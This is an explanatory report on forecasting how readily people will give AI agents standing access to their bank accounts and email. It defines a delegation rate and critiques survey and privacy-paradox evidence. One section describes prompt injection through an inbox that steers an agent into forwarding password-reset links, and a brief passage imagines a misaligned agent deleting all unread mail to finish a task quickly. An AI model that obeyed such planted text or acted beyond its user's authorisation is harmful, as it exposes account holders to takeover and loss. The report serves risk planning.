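# Forecasting how readily people will give AI agents access to their accounts

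## Account access, AI agents and the quantity to forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf. It might search a mailbox for an old receipt, sort a year of card payments or fill in a form on a website. To work inside someone's accounts, it needs account access, which is a working permission from the account holder to read from an account or act in it. The quantity to forecast is how many people will grant this access, for which accounts and with how much freedom to act. Anyone planning for failures needs this forecast because the damage an agent can do depends on which accounts people have opened to it.

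### A bank account and an inbox

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, wants help with her spending. She opens the finance page in ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, and presses the button to connect her bank. The connection runs through Plaid, a financial aggregator. Financial aggregators are companies that connect people's bank accounts to other apps with their consent.

Plaid's *Link overview* describes the standard exchange. The app's server requests a short-lived token from Plaid. The token opens Plaid's window on Dana's screen, where she picks her bank from a list. If her bank is one of the many large US banks that handle the login themselves, Plaid sends her to the bank's own site or app, where she signs in, chooses which accounts to share and comes back. At other banks, she signs in inside Plaid's window, according to Plaid's *OAuth guide*. Plaid then issues a "public token", valid for 30 minutes,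 and the app's server exchanges it for a permanent access token, which it stores. An access token is a string a service issues so that software can use an account without the password.

From then on, ChatGPT can fetch Dana's balances, transactions, investments and debts automatically, even when she is away from her desk. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) specifies that ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or change anything. The token belongs to a login, which may cover several accounts. Plaid's *Glossary* gives the example of a customer whose one login opens both a checking and a savings account, so a single connection with a single token covers both.

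Next she connects Gmail. Google shows her a consent screen directly, without an intermediary. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported that ChatGPT asks for a permission named gmail.modify, which Google defines as reading, composing and sending mail. The permission excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Dana cannot allow reading but refuse sending, because ChatGPT will not connect a Google app until the user approves every permission it requests for that app (OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to press "Select all").

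So OpenAI now holds a read-only view of her money and a read-and-write permission for her mail. It has neither password.

### Ways of granting access, and of taking it back

Dana used tokens both times. People also give software access to their accounts through a shared password, a logged-in browser session or a stored payment card. These methods differ a lot in how much access they give and how people revoke it.

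Sharing the password is the crudest way to give an app access to an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most access tokens, lists the drawbacks. The app has to store the password, and it can reach everything the password opens for as long as the password works. The owner can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it. A break-in at any of those apps exposes the password. Less crude forms of password sharing are still in use. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, users connect iCloud Mail by entering an app-specific password, which Apple generates for a single program and the user can cancel without changing the main one.

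An access token, by contrast, has a stated scope and lifetime. Google's access tokens usually last about an hour, but a service may also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens, so access can last for years. The main weakness of access tokens is theft, because many are "bearer" tokens, which anyone who holds them can use (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*). Some issuers also require other credentials. Plaid's token works only with the app's own client ID and secret, so a thief who copies only a table of tokens gains very little.

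Dana can end token access from either side:

- In ChatGPT she disconnects the account. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* promises to delete the synced bank data within 30 days. Whatever has already found its way into her conversations stays there until she deletes those as well.
- At the provider she removes the app. Google keeps a page of linked apps for this purpose, and many banks offer something similar. Chase insists on it: a customer who wants to narrow what Plaid can see has to do so in Chase's own security settings.
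- Changing her Google password also works for mail. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes how the change cancels the tokens of apps that reach a user's mail, with a few exceptions, such as scripts built on Google's own Apps Script.

She can also wait for the access to lapse. Plaid's access tokens never expire, but the bank consent behind them often does. Capital One, Citibank and PNC require renewal every 12 months, USAA every 18 months, and European banks typically every 180 days. Chase is not on Plaid's list of US institutions that require renewal. Gmail connections can lapse too. *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, a support page from the email-connection software company Nylas, lists six months without use as one cause.

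A logged-in browser session relies on a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser after a login to identify the user on later visits. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's remote browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, has been able to keep these cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user types the password into a form that the model cannot see, and the login persists for later tasks until it expires. Hiding the password from the model gives only limited protection because, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* pointed out, the cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. Unlike a token, a cookie has no defined scope, so on most sites whoever has the session can do nearly everything the owner could do after logging in. The user can end this access by clearing the browser data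 in ChatGPT's settings.

An agent can also work in the person's own browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a Chrome extension that lets ChatGPT use sites where the person is already signed in. Installing it may give ChatGPT access to dozens of accounts without the person connecting each one, so forecasters have no list of connected accounts to count.

A stored payment card lets the agent spend up to the card's limit at any merchant that accepts the details, but shows it nothing about the account behind the card. Deleting the card from the agent's settings ends the arrangement unless somebody has copied the number, in which case the owner needs the issuer to block the card and send a new one.

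### Permission levels and standing access

Permission level means what the agent is allowed to do with an account. The lowest level is read only, and Dana's bank connection is a clear example because ChatGPT has no tool for moving her money. At the next level, the agent can act but needs the person's approval each time. At the highest level, it acts without asking, within preset limits.

Commercial products divide these levels more finely. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT requests approval even before reading. "Allow read actions" lets it read without approval but not make changes. Both settings belong to the middle level. "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions" both belong to the highest level, though their limits are very different. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers a browser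 extension that lets the assistant Claude operate websites. The extension has three modes. In one, the user approves each action. In another, Claude screens its own actions and pauses when it judges that it should. In the third, nothing checks the actions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, the screening mode is the default in one version of the product, so a user who never changes the setting may already be at the highest level.

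These settings control when the product asks for approval, but they don't change the underlying token. If Dana sets Gmail to "Always ask", ChatGPT will check with her before sending each message, but the token still permits sending. OpenAI notes that changing a setting does not revoke access already granted. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to count the setting or the token's scope. The setting is the better guide to what an agent will do in normal use. For the risk of a stolen token, the scope matters and the setting is nearly irrelevant, because a thief can use the token without going through ChatGPT.

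How long access lasts is separate from its level. Standing access lasts beyond the task until someone revokes it or it expires, while one-off access ends with the task. Both of Dana's connections are standing, so work can start without her. For example, OpenAI lets eligible users create a task that runs whenever a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account. The two kinds of access can also be combined. Some ChatGPT plugins support asset trades through a connected brokerage. The connection is standing, but each trade needs its own explicit confirmation, which no saved setting can replace.

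One-off access is probably rarer than people suppose. Someone who signs in to a shop through the cloud browser so the agent can return one parcel may think of that as a single errand, but the session stays open by default. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a "logged out" mode in ChatGPT's Atlas browser, in which the agent starts with no existing logins and enters an account only with specific approval, but the user has to choose this mode. Uploading a bank statement as a file should not count as account access, because it hands over data without opening the account.

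### Why the inbox matters more than most accounts

Most online services let a customer who has forgotten a password request a reset link by email, so anyone who can read the inbox can take over many of the accounts registered to that address. Suppose Dana's AI agent can read Dana's email. An outsider enters Dana's address on a shop's login page and clicks "forgot password", and the shop emails Dana a link. If the outsider can get the agent to pass the link on, they can set a new password and take over the account. Services that email one-time login codes are vulnerable to the same trick.

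An agent needs very little permission to do this. Gmail's narrowest mail permissions are not enough, since one shows only headers and labels and another only allows sending. But the plain read-only permission reveals the body of the message, which contains the reset link. Read-only access is a cautious choice for a bank connection, but for an inbox it can amount to control of other accounts. The broader permission that ChatGPT requests is somewhat riskier, because it also lets an agent hide the reset notice from Dana by moving it to the trash.

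Access to an inbox puts only some of the accounts registered to it at risk, because some services require a code from the customer's phone or an authenticator app as well as an emailed link. Banks commonly ask for more than control of an inbox. For most people, the number of accounts at risk will still be well above one. Readers will learn little about risk from a forecast that groups inboxes with, say, music services.

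Dana's agent could pass on that link because someone had compromised it. An agent is compromised when an outsider steers it or has stolen its access tokens. One way to steer an agent is prompt injection, which means planting text in a page, message or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. Inboxes are exposed to this because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the agent. If a new message triggers a task, the sender also chooses when the task runs.

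A misaligned agent acts against what its user intends or has authorised, without any outside attacker being involved. If asked to clear out old newsletters, it might delete every unread email because that is quickest.

### Defining the delegation rate

"How readily will people give AI agents access to their accounts?" has no answer as it stands. One forecaster could reply 2% and another 20%, and both could be right about the same people. The quantity to forecast is the delegation rate, the share of a stated population that has given an agent access at a stated permission level on a stated date:

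delegation rate = (people in the population with access of the stated kind) ÷ (all people in the population)

In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 200 have connected a bank account or an inbox to an AI agent at some point by 31 December 2027. Of those, 70 have since disconnected or let the consent lapse, 50 have only a bank connection left, and 80 still have an inbox connected. Among the people with a connected inbox, 60 have the agent ask before it sends anything, and 20 let it send on its own.

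| Who counts | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever connected a bank account or an inbox | 200 | 20% |
| Has an inbox connected on 31 December 2027, at any level | 80 | 8% |
| Has an inbox connected on that date, and the agent may send without asking | 20 | 2% |

The figures differ by a factor of ten even though nobody in the town has lied or misremembered. The choice of denominator can be just as misleading. If only 400 of the adults use an AI assistant, the 80 with a connected inbox are 8% of adults but 20% of assistant users. In a headline, that 20% would look the same as the 20% in the first row.

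For a fixed group of people, the "ever connected" figure can only rise, so it will show growth even while users are leaving. The "connected now" figure can also fall, and some of the people who drop out may not have decided to disconnect. For example, a Capital One customer who linked an account in January 2027 and ignored the renewal notice drops out in January 2028. A workable test for "connected now" is whether the agent could open the account on the stated date without the person doing anything further. This test excludes lapsed consents but includes forgotten connections and live cookies in remote browsers.

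The rate counts people, not accounts. Dana adds one to the numerator for bank access even if her one login exposes three accounts. Converting a count of people to a count of accounts requires a separate estimate of accounts per person, which is best kept out of the rate.

A resolvable question might read, "On 31 December 2027, what share of US adults will have a personal email inbox that at least one AI agent can send from without asking for approval each time?" This wording specifies the population, account type, permission level and date, and "will have" means the agent is connected on that date. The one hard case left is an agent that works in a person's own browser, where they are already signed in to their email. It should count if its settings let it send mail without asking for approval each time, and the resolution rules should include this before anyone makes a forecast.

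## Reading surveys of willingness

Surveys are the most plentiful evidence on the delegation rate, but the share of people willing to hand something over to an AI agent is 6%, 23%, 42% or 74%, depending on the survey. Most of this spread comes from differences in the questions, which range from whether people would let an agent return a pair of shoes to whether they would let it spend their money unsupervised. Few surveys cover account access.

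### The Financial Conduct Authority's study

The most useful survey of 2026 comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK and wanted evidence for its review of how AI will change retail finance. The polling firm Yonder questioned 5,026 people online in April for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. All of them had an everyday bank account, as about 98% of UK adults do, and Yonder set quotas for age, region, internet ability and several other traits. Even with these quotas, members of an online panel are probably a little more at ease with technology than other people.

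One question asked whether, in general, people would be willing to give an AI "real time access to your banking and financial data". Overall, 13% said yes, 70% said no and 17% didn't know. Among the 3,473 respondents who had used AI, 18% said yes, 63% said no and 19% didn't know.

Subtraction gives a rough estimate of willingness among people who haven't used AI. The willing 13% of the whole sample is about 650 people, and the willing 18% of AI users is about 625. That leaves fewer than 30 willing people among the other 1,553, or roughly 2% (the published percentages are rounded, so it could be as high as 5%). By the same arithmetic, about 86% of non-users said no and 12% didn't know. Most of the undecided people in the survey were AI users.

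Yonder also tested five imaginary services, which covered moving money between accounts, switching financial products, managing insurance, borrowing, and saving and investing. Each respondent saw one service in three versions with increasing autonomy, which correspond closely to the three permission levels. In the first version, the AI reads accounts or documents and also makes suggestions. The table gives the percentage who said they would "definitely" or "probably" use each version if it were available now.

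| Group | Suggests only | Acts with permission each time | Acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Have used AI | 48 | 40 | 28 |
| Aged 18–24 | 49 | 40 | 27 |
| Aged 25–34 | 48 | 37 | 30 |
| Aged 35–44 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| Aged 45–54 | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Aged 55–64 | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| Aged 65–74 | 21 | 18 | 9 |
| Aged 75 and over | 17 | 14 | 7 |

Willingness hardly changes with age until the mid-forties and then drops quickly. The age gap is wider when the agent has more autonomy. The youngest group is about three times as willing as the oldest to use the version of the agent that only makes suggestions, and nearly four times as willing to use the one that acts alone.

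Most respondents who said yes said "probably" rather than "definitely". 7% would "definitely" use the first version, 5% the second and 4% the third, so four-fifths of the 20% who accept an AI acting alone said "probably". The order of the versions may also have exaggerated the fall from 36% to 20%. Everyone saw the most autonomous version last, right after two less autonomous ones, and may have judged it against them. The difference might have been smaller if separate groups had each seen a single version.

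The FCA suggests that willingness could increase as people become more familiar with AI, because AI users are much more open to these services. That may be right, but people who liked the idea of AI took it up first. Someone who starts using a chatbot reluctantly in 2027 may never be as willing as someone who rushed to try one in 2023. A forecaster who applies the AI users' 28% to a future where everyone uses AI assumes that familiarity explains the entire difference.

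### The same access in different words

In the first version of the money-moving service, an AI checks the customer's bank accounts and warns of trouble, such as a bill they can't cover, but leaves any action to them. While 24% would use this service, only 13% agreed to the up-to-date bank data access it needs when the question named no purpose. The third version, in which the AI moves money by itself, requires the same access plus the power to move money, yet 16% would use it, which is also above 13%.

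Part of the gap between 13% and 24% may come from the answer scales. The access question offered only yes, no and don't know, so people leaning towards yes had no answer that fitted well, whereas the service question offered "probably". Yonder never asked the plain question on the longer scale, so the study can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the scale. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the sampling error on 24% is under three points either way, even though only about 1,000 people saw the money-moving service.

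Another result from the study may help explain why the plain question does so badly. Yonder asked whether people trust AI tools to handle personal information responsibly, and 15% said yes, including 21% of those who had used AI and 3% of those who never had. These figures are close to the 13%, 18% and roughly 2% who said they would grant access. With no benefit to weigh, people seem to have answered the access question as if it were about data handling.

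The purpose of the service also matters. The suggestions-only version scored 46% for reviewing insurance policies and 24% for watching bank accounts. A writer quoting the FCA on whether people would let an AI look at their finances could therefore choose 13%, 24%, 36% or 46%, all from the same sample. For bank access, 24% is the best of these. The insurance service would mostly need to see policies, and the 36% is an average across all five services.

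### How many had already given access

The same survey gives an estimate of behaviour. 769 respondents, 15% of the sample, were using AI for tasks such as budgeting, managing debt or reviewing a pension. Of these, 14% said they gave it "ongoing access to my personal data, accounts, or software". 14% of 15% is about 2% of all respondents, or some 108 people. (The FCA's own headline figure for AI use is 16%, because it leaves out the 8% of people who reported no personal finance tasks.)

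Another question went to the 630 people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, and 9% of them, about 57 people, had given ongoing access. The two groups overlap heavily. Even if no one who gave access is in both groups, the total is 165 people, or 3.3% of the sample, so the share of the sample that gave access is between 2% and a little over 3%.

The share with a connected bank account is probably lower still, since "personal data, accounts, or software" would include a calendar or a folder of photos. People are also bad at recognising an AI agent. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC asked 4,073 US adults whether they had ever used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules. One percent said yes and 29% were unsure. Most of those who said yes described ordinary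 automation, such as overdraft protection or scheduled transfers. Some of the FCA's 2% may have made the same mistake.

The 2% is about a sixth of the 13% who said they would grant access. That fraction is not a conversion rate, because the two questions cover different kinds of access and people have many reasons for not acting on what they tell a pollster.

### Surveys by companies with something to sell

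Companies with a commercial interest in the answer paid for most of the other surveys. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey by Accenture, a consulting firm that advises consumer brands on adapting to AI. Visa (2026), which runs a card payment network, hired the Harris Poll for its survey and had earlier worked with YouGov on another. Okta, which sells login software, published its results in the *Customer Identity Trends Report* under its Auth0 brand. The survey covered in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) came from SEON, which sells fraud prevention.

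*Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) comes from EY, a consulting and accounting firm that advises financial companies, among others. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* comes from PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers payments. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* is a free summary of research that Forrester sells to businesses. Unlike these three, Consumer Reports is a nonprofit, best known for product testing.

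| Survey | Subject of the question | Sample | Sponsor's business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Agent carries out specific tasks; chooses a purchase for approval; buys on its own | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | Consulting | 74%; 32%; 9% |
| Visa | Trust generative AI to handle payments; trust Visa to handle an agent's payments | 2,065 US adults, about 1,030 per brand, May 2026 | Card payments | 23%; 61% |
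| YouGov | Likely to let AI make purchases for them | 1,000 Americans, no later than October 2025 | Card payments (Visa) | 42% |
| Bacudo | Would share financial information with an agent; uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they requested | 2,026 US adults, published November 2026 | Fraud prevention (SEON) | 15%; 50% |
| Auth0 | Let AI handle as much as possible; let it handle only routine tasks | Consumers worldwide, 2026 | Login software (Okta) | 6%; 32% |
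| EY | Used AI for savings or investment decisions in the past six months | Over 18,000 people in 23 countries, published May 2026 | Accounting and consulting | 49% |
| PYMNTS | "Yes" to AI agents for shopping | 2,299 US adults, published January 2026 | Payments news and research | 70% |
| Forrester | Uncomfortable with an agent paying alone, even within preset limits | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | Research for businesses | About 75% |
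| Consumer Reports | Comfortable with an agent moving money between their accounts to avoid fees, without approval each time | 4,073 US adults, September–October 2025 | Product ratings (nonprofit) | 32% |

Accenture's three figures fall steeply because each describes a different amount of freedom for the agent. The 74% covers errands such as renewing a subscription or complaining about a purchase. The report's introduction describes the 32% as people "ready to hand over purchase decisions", but in its fuller definition the customer approves the agent's choice before any payment. Only 9% would grant the highest permission level, which lets the agent buy on its own. The report also opens with another 74%, the share who would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. Given the 9%, this second 74% probably reflects people's opinions of their friends as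 shoppers more than their willingness to let an agent buy for them.

Visa's survey shows the clearest sponsor effect. In it, 23% of Americans said they trust generative AI to handle their payments, and 61% said they would trust Visa to handle an agent's payments. The second question is about Visa, whose cards many respondents already carry, but later accounts treated it as a question about agents. Visa's product chief wrote that trust reaches 61% when Visa secures the transaction (Forestell, 2026, *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*). PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* describes the 61% as people who would trust an agent to make payments if Visa were involved.

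A familiar payment company may make people more willing to delegate, but the other surveys give little support to an effect this large. Forrester found low trust whichever company supplied the shopping agent. In the FCA study, only 13% put an offer from a financial provider they already trust among the three things most likely to get them to use AI for money matters. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* shows that people trust some suppliers more than others, but a person can rank suppliers without wanting to use any of them. Just over a quarter would most trust autonomous AI from their digital wallet provider, nearly a fifth from a card issuer and 16% from a merchant.

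In YouGov's survey, 42% of respondents said they were likely to let AI buy for them, but 81% of that group would not be comfortable with it spending more than $100 without authorisation. That leaves about 8% of all respondents. The likely and unlikely answers also add up to 100%, so people without an opinion either had to choose a side or were left out of the result.

In Okta's results, 6% of consumers worldwide want AI to handle as much as possible, and 32% would let it handle routine tasks but make the important decisions themselves. *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported 37% for North America, which seems to combine the two groups. If so, most of the 37% described as ready to let AI "make final decisions" would keep the important ones for themselves. The article also reported that willingness passes 50% for most uses when people can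 approve or undo the action.

EY's 49% measures use, so it includes someone who asks a chatbot what an index fund is and then buys one, without ever connecting an account. PYMNTS asked about 54 possible uses, and if its 70% counts everyone who liked at least one, the figure could be high mostly because the list is long.

A forecaster can't correct for all this by marking down the commercial surveys, because their figures aren't consistently higher. For an agent that acts alone, Okta reports 6%, Accenture 9% and the FCA 20%, while the highest figure, 32%, comes from Consumer Reports, which doesn't sell an agent. The figures differ because the surveys asked people to agree to different things. Consumer Reports asked whether they would be comfortable, which commits them to nothing, and gave the agent a helpful purpose. The FCA asked whether they would use the service, and half as many said yes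 for an AI that moves money by itself. Okta made people choose one general attitude to AI from a list of four, so only real enthusiasts picked the top one. Sponsorship affects the choice of headline more than the figures. Visa's release presents Visa as the most trusted brand, and SEON's survey dwells on fear of fraud.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, compared a much wider range of tasks. They recruited 289 US adults through their own contacts and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do the task completely, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

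Travel had the highest average, 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health had the lowest, at 1.51. Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but the average doesn't show how divided people were. For their finance task, 19% wanted no AI involvement, the second-highest refusal rate of any area, and 17% wanted the AI to do all of it, the third-highest rate of full delegation. Communication had the highest rate of full delegation, at 25%.

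Trust in the agent predicted these answers best. Holding other factors constant, one extra point on the five-point trust scale went with 0.47 of a point more delegation. Having already used AI for that task added 0.16. Privacy concern had an effect of 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Because that estimate holds trust constant, it leaves out any effect privacy concern has by lowering trust. Personal finance tied with mental health for the most privacy concern, and in the FCA study 59% ranked distrust of what AI would do with their data among their main barriers. Privacy concern probably does matter, even if it adds little to a forecast that already accounts for trust.

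Wheeler and colleagues also let people who wanted at least some AI involvement describe in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. Only 9% of the usable descriptions explicitly included a request to keep review, approval or the final say. When Consumer Reports gave people a list of things that might make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions, 45% ticked being able to approve each action. The two groups differ, but many people will still accept an approval step as a good idea without having thought of it themselves, so a forecaster should be wary of assuming that users will look for the setting that provides it.

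These results are better for ranking tasks than for estimating a delegation rate. Every participant had used AI before, 54% used chatbots at least daily and 62% had a positive attitude to the technology. Wanting help with a task is also different from giving an agent access to an account to get it. For example, the communication tasks included drafting messages, which a person can do by pasting text into a chatbot without connecting an inbox. One finance task, combining information from bank accounts, investments and financial apps, is close to Dana's bank connection, but each task got fewer than 60 answers on average, too few to give a reliable figure for a single task.

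### Choosing a number to carry forward

A forecaster usually needs one survey figure as a starting point. This procedure avoids the worst mistakes:

1. Match the permission level. Discard every survey result about a level other than the one the forecast concerns. If a report's summary and its definition of the question disagree, use the definition.
2. Prefer a question that names a particular service and says what it does with the account. People will face an offer of that kind when they decide. A trusted brand in the question is no substitute, and "would use" is a better answer than "would trust" or "would be comfortable".
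3. Keep the "don't know" group separate. The FCA's plain access question should go forward as 13% yes, 70% no and 17% undecided. Dropping the undecided turns 13% into 16%, and splitting them evenly turns it into 21.5%. Both changes add willing people whom nobody has found.

For a read-only bank connection like Dana's, this suggests using the FCA's 24%, with its 13% as a low estimate. The figure is 21% if the agent can move money with approval each time, and 16% if it can do so without approval. These figures are British. The closest American figure is SEON's, where 15% would share financial information with an agent. That is close to the FCA's 13% on a question with similarly little detail, so willingness may be similar in the two countries.

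Willingness to open an inbox is harder to forecast, because none of these results is about email. Two findings weakly suggest that people would open an inbox more readily than a bank account. SEON found 34% willing to share calendar access, more than twice the share for financial information, and Wheeler and colleagues found more interest in delegating communication than finance. For an agent that sends email without asking, the closest match is the FCA's range of 16% to 24% across its five services at the highest permission level. A forecaster with a budget would do better to commission a survey question that describes an assistant that reads and answers personal email, states that it sends without asking each time, and offers "don't know" as an answer.

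## Correcting surveys for the gap between words and behaviour

In the FCA's poll, 70% of people said they wouldn't give an AI real-time access to their bank data, and 13% said they would. Some of the refusers will end up giving access and some of the willing never will, so a forecaster has to adjust the predicted delegation rate up for the first group and down for the second. Correcting for the refusers deserves more effort, since there are over five times as many of them.

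For people who say they would refuse an agent access, most of the evidence comes from research on the privacy paradox, the finding that people disclose more data than their stated privacy concerns would predict. Evidence about people who say they would grant access comes from psychology and marketing, where researchers have long compared people's intentions with their behaviour.

### Privacy experiments

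*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) compared what people said about their privacy with what they did in an online shop. The volunteers, nearly all of them students in Berlin, shopped for a camera or a winter jacket. Anyone who bought something would spend their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount. Before shopping, they answered questions about which personal data they would reveal online and under what conditions, and signed one of two versions of a privacy statement. In one, the data would go to a reputable European company and the shopper had rights under EU law. In the other, the data would go to an anonymous organisation, and the researchers said they didn't know how it would use them.

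Inside the shop, the volunteers met an animated sales bot called Luci. Its first page had a space for a home address, with no reason given for filling it in, and a button to skip it. Luci then offered 56 multiple-choice questions to help them choose a product. Some had little to do with cameras or jackets, such as how photogenic or conceited the shoppers thought they were, and every question had a "no answer" button.

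The researchers used the questionnaire to sort 171 shoppers into four groups. Of the 50 shoppers in the most guarded group, the "privacy fundamentalists", 13 typed in their home address. On average, the fundamentalists answered 86% of the questions from the bot, Luci, only ten percentage points less than the least concerned group. The harsher privacy statement made no clear difference to how much people told Luci.

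The address result looks less paradoxical when the groups are compared, since the share of people who gave their address fell from 64% in the least concerned group to 26% in the most concerned. The questionnaire was therefore a decent guide to who would hold back, and was misleading only to those who took "fundamentalist" to mean someone who would never disclose their address.

*The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) traces the term "privacy paradox" to a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. They compared what information people said they would disclose with what they disclosed when asked for it, and found that people disclosed more than they had said they would. This design suits forecasting because the survey question and the later request are about the same data.

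Most other experiments compare behaviour with a vaguer attitude. Solove describes one by Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch, who had people in Germany buy a DVD from one of two online shops. One shop was a euro cheaper but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly all the buyers chose the cheaper shop, although 75% said they had a very strong interest in data protection.

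*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested whether people put a stable price on privacy. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered women a Visa gift card for filling in a survey. One card was anonymous and worth $10, while the other was worth $12 but let the researchers link the shopper's name to her purchases. Some women received one card and could then swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two from a sheet that described both.

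| Starting point | Shoppers | Finished with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card | 71 | 52.1% |
| Held neither; sheet described the anonymous card first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Held neither; sheet described the identified card first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Held the identified $12 card | 62 | 9.7% |

All the women in the table chose between the same two cards, but the share who kept their purchases private varied fivefold between groups. The order of the cards on the sheet had a weaker effect than holding a card, and that effect could be due to chance. In a further group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it, so the shoppers evidently understood the terms and preferred anonymity when it cost nothing.

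A person who has never connected an agent resembles the women in the top row, who started with privacy. Nearly half of them gave it up for two dollars. The bottom row is closer to what would happen if a bank built an agent into its own app and left customers to switch it off. People in that row started without privacy, and fewer than one in ten paid two dollars to get it. Both comparisons are loose, because a gift card reveals only what its owner buys with it, and she can buy anything embarrassing with cash.

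*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with thousands of MIT students who were choosing a digital wallet, which is software for holding digital currency. Offering students a pizza sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Changing the order in which the wallets appeared on the screen also changed which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences, and telling them more about the trade-offs didn't help. Although published in 2026, the paper first appeared in 2017, so it isn't new evidence about how people behave in the age of AI agents.

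Solove also describes a Gmail study by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, which is the closest this research comes to studying access to an inbox. They asked people about Google's automated analysis of email content. On average, respondents rated it 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for a service that didn't do it. Among those who would pay, the median amount was $15 a year. This shows that people put up with a machine reading their mail when it comes as part of a service they already use. It is harder to say whether they would let a new service read an existing inbox.

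The FCA's survey offers some self-reported evidence about today's chatbots. Among people using AI for personal finance tasks, 24% said they uploaded personal documents such as bank statements, and 14% said they gave it ongoing access. People seem to use AI for their finances despite worrying about the risks. Yonder listed 12 risks of AI in financial services, including hacking and misuse of data. People who already used AI for their finances were highly concerned about 7.1 of these on average, compared with 8.4 for the whole sample.

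### Objections to the paradox

Solove argues that there is no paradox to explain. He writes that people's attitudes to privacy are general, while their behaviour reflects decisions about risk in a particular setting. A woman may value privacy highly and still give a retailer her address for a dollar, because she expects nothing worse than catalogues. She would behave differently if a stalker asked for it. The DVD buyers may have seen little risk in disclosing their incomes, since the shops had to obey European data protection law. Solove also cites Zeynep Tufekci's work on social media profiles, where many people listed their religion and sexual orientation. Men's odds of listing a phone number were three times women's, perhaps because women expected more unwanted calls.

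If Solove is right, a forecaster should look at how specific a refusal is. Someone who says that privacy matters and then tells a shop her date of birth hasn't changed her mind. The FCA asked a much narrower question, about giving an AI real-time access to named data. Experiments that begin with general concern about privacy will therefore exaggerate how many people who refused in the FCA's survey will later grant access.

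The question didn't name a company, purpose or benefit, so a good offer could still persuade some of those who refused. More people would use Yonder's account-watching service (24%) than agreed to access in general (13%), but the 17% who were undecided could account for the whole difference, so this result doesn't prove that anyone who refused changed their mind.

Across studies, people who worry more about privacy do disclose less. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh et al., 2017) pooled 166 studies covering 75,269 participants in 34 countries. Privacy concern didn't predict whether people used social networks, which fits the privacy paradox. However, concerned people were less likely to use online services and share information, and more likely to take protective measures. Most of these relationships were about as strong for behaviour as for intentions, but the exception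 was information sharing, the outcome most like account access.

A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) concluded that the privacy paradox exists. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun (2021) disputed the meta-analysis's logic, called some of its results implausible, and objected that it tested the paradox using only the direct effect of concern on disclosure. This test would miss any indirect effect, which could occur if, for example, concern makes people see more risk in a request.

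Meta-analyses of this kind can show whether worried people disclose less than others, but a forecaster needs to know how many worried people still disclose. In Luci's shop, more concerned people were much less likely to give an address, but a quarter of the most concerned group still gave one.

### Why refusers might change course

One explanation for the privacy paradox is that people are tempted by an immediate reward and ignore a harm that may come later. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested this in an online field experiment and found that uncertainty about the risk drives the apparently paradoxical choices. People who can't tell how dangerous a disclosure is may reasonably choose either to share or to withhold. If this holds for AI agents, refusals could change quickly as people learn more. Several years without a serious theft would probably persuade many refusers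 to grant access, while a widely reported theft could lead them to keep refusing.

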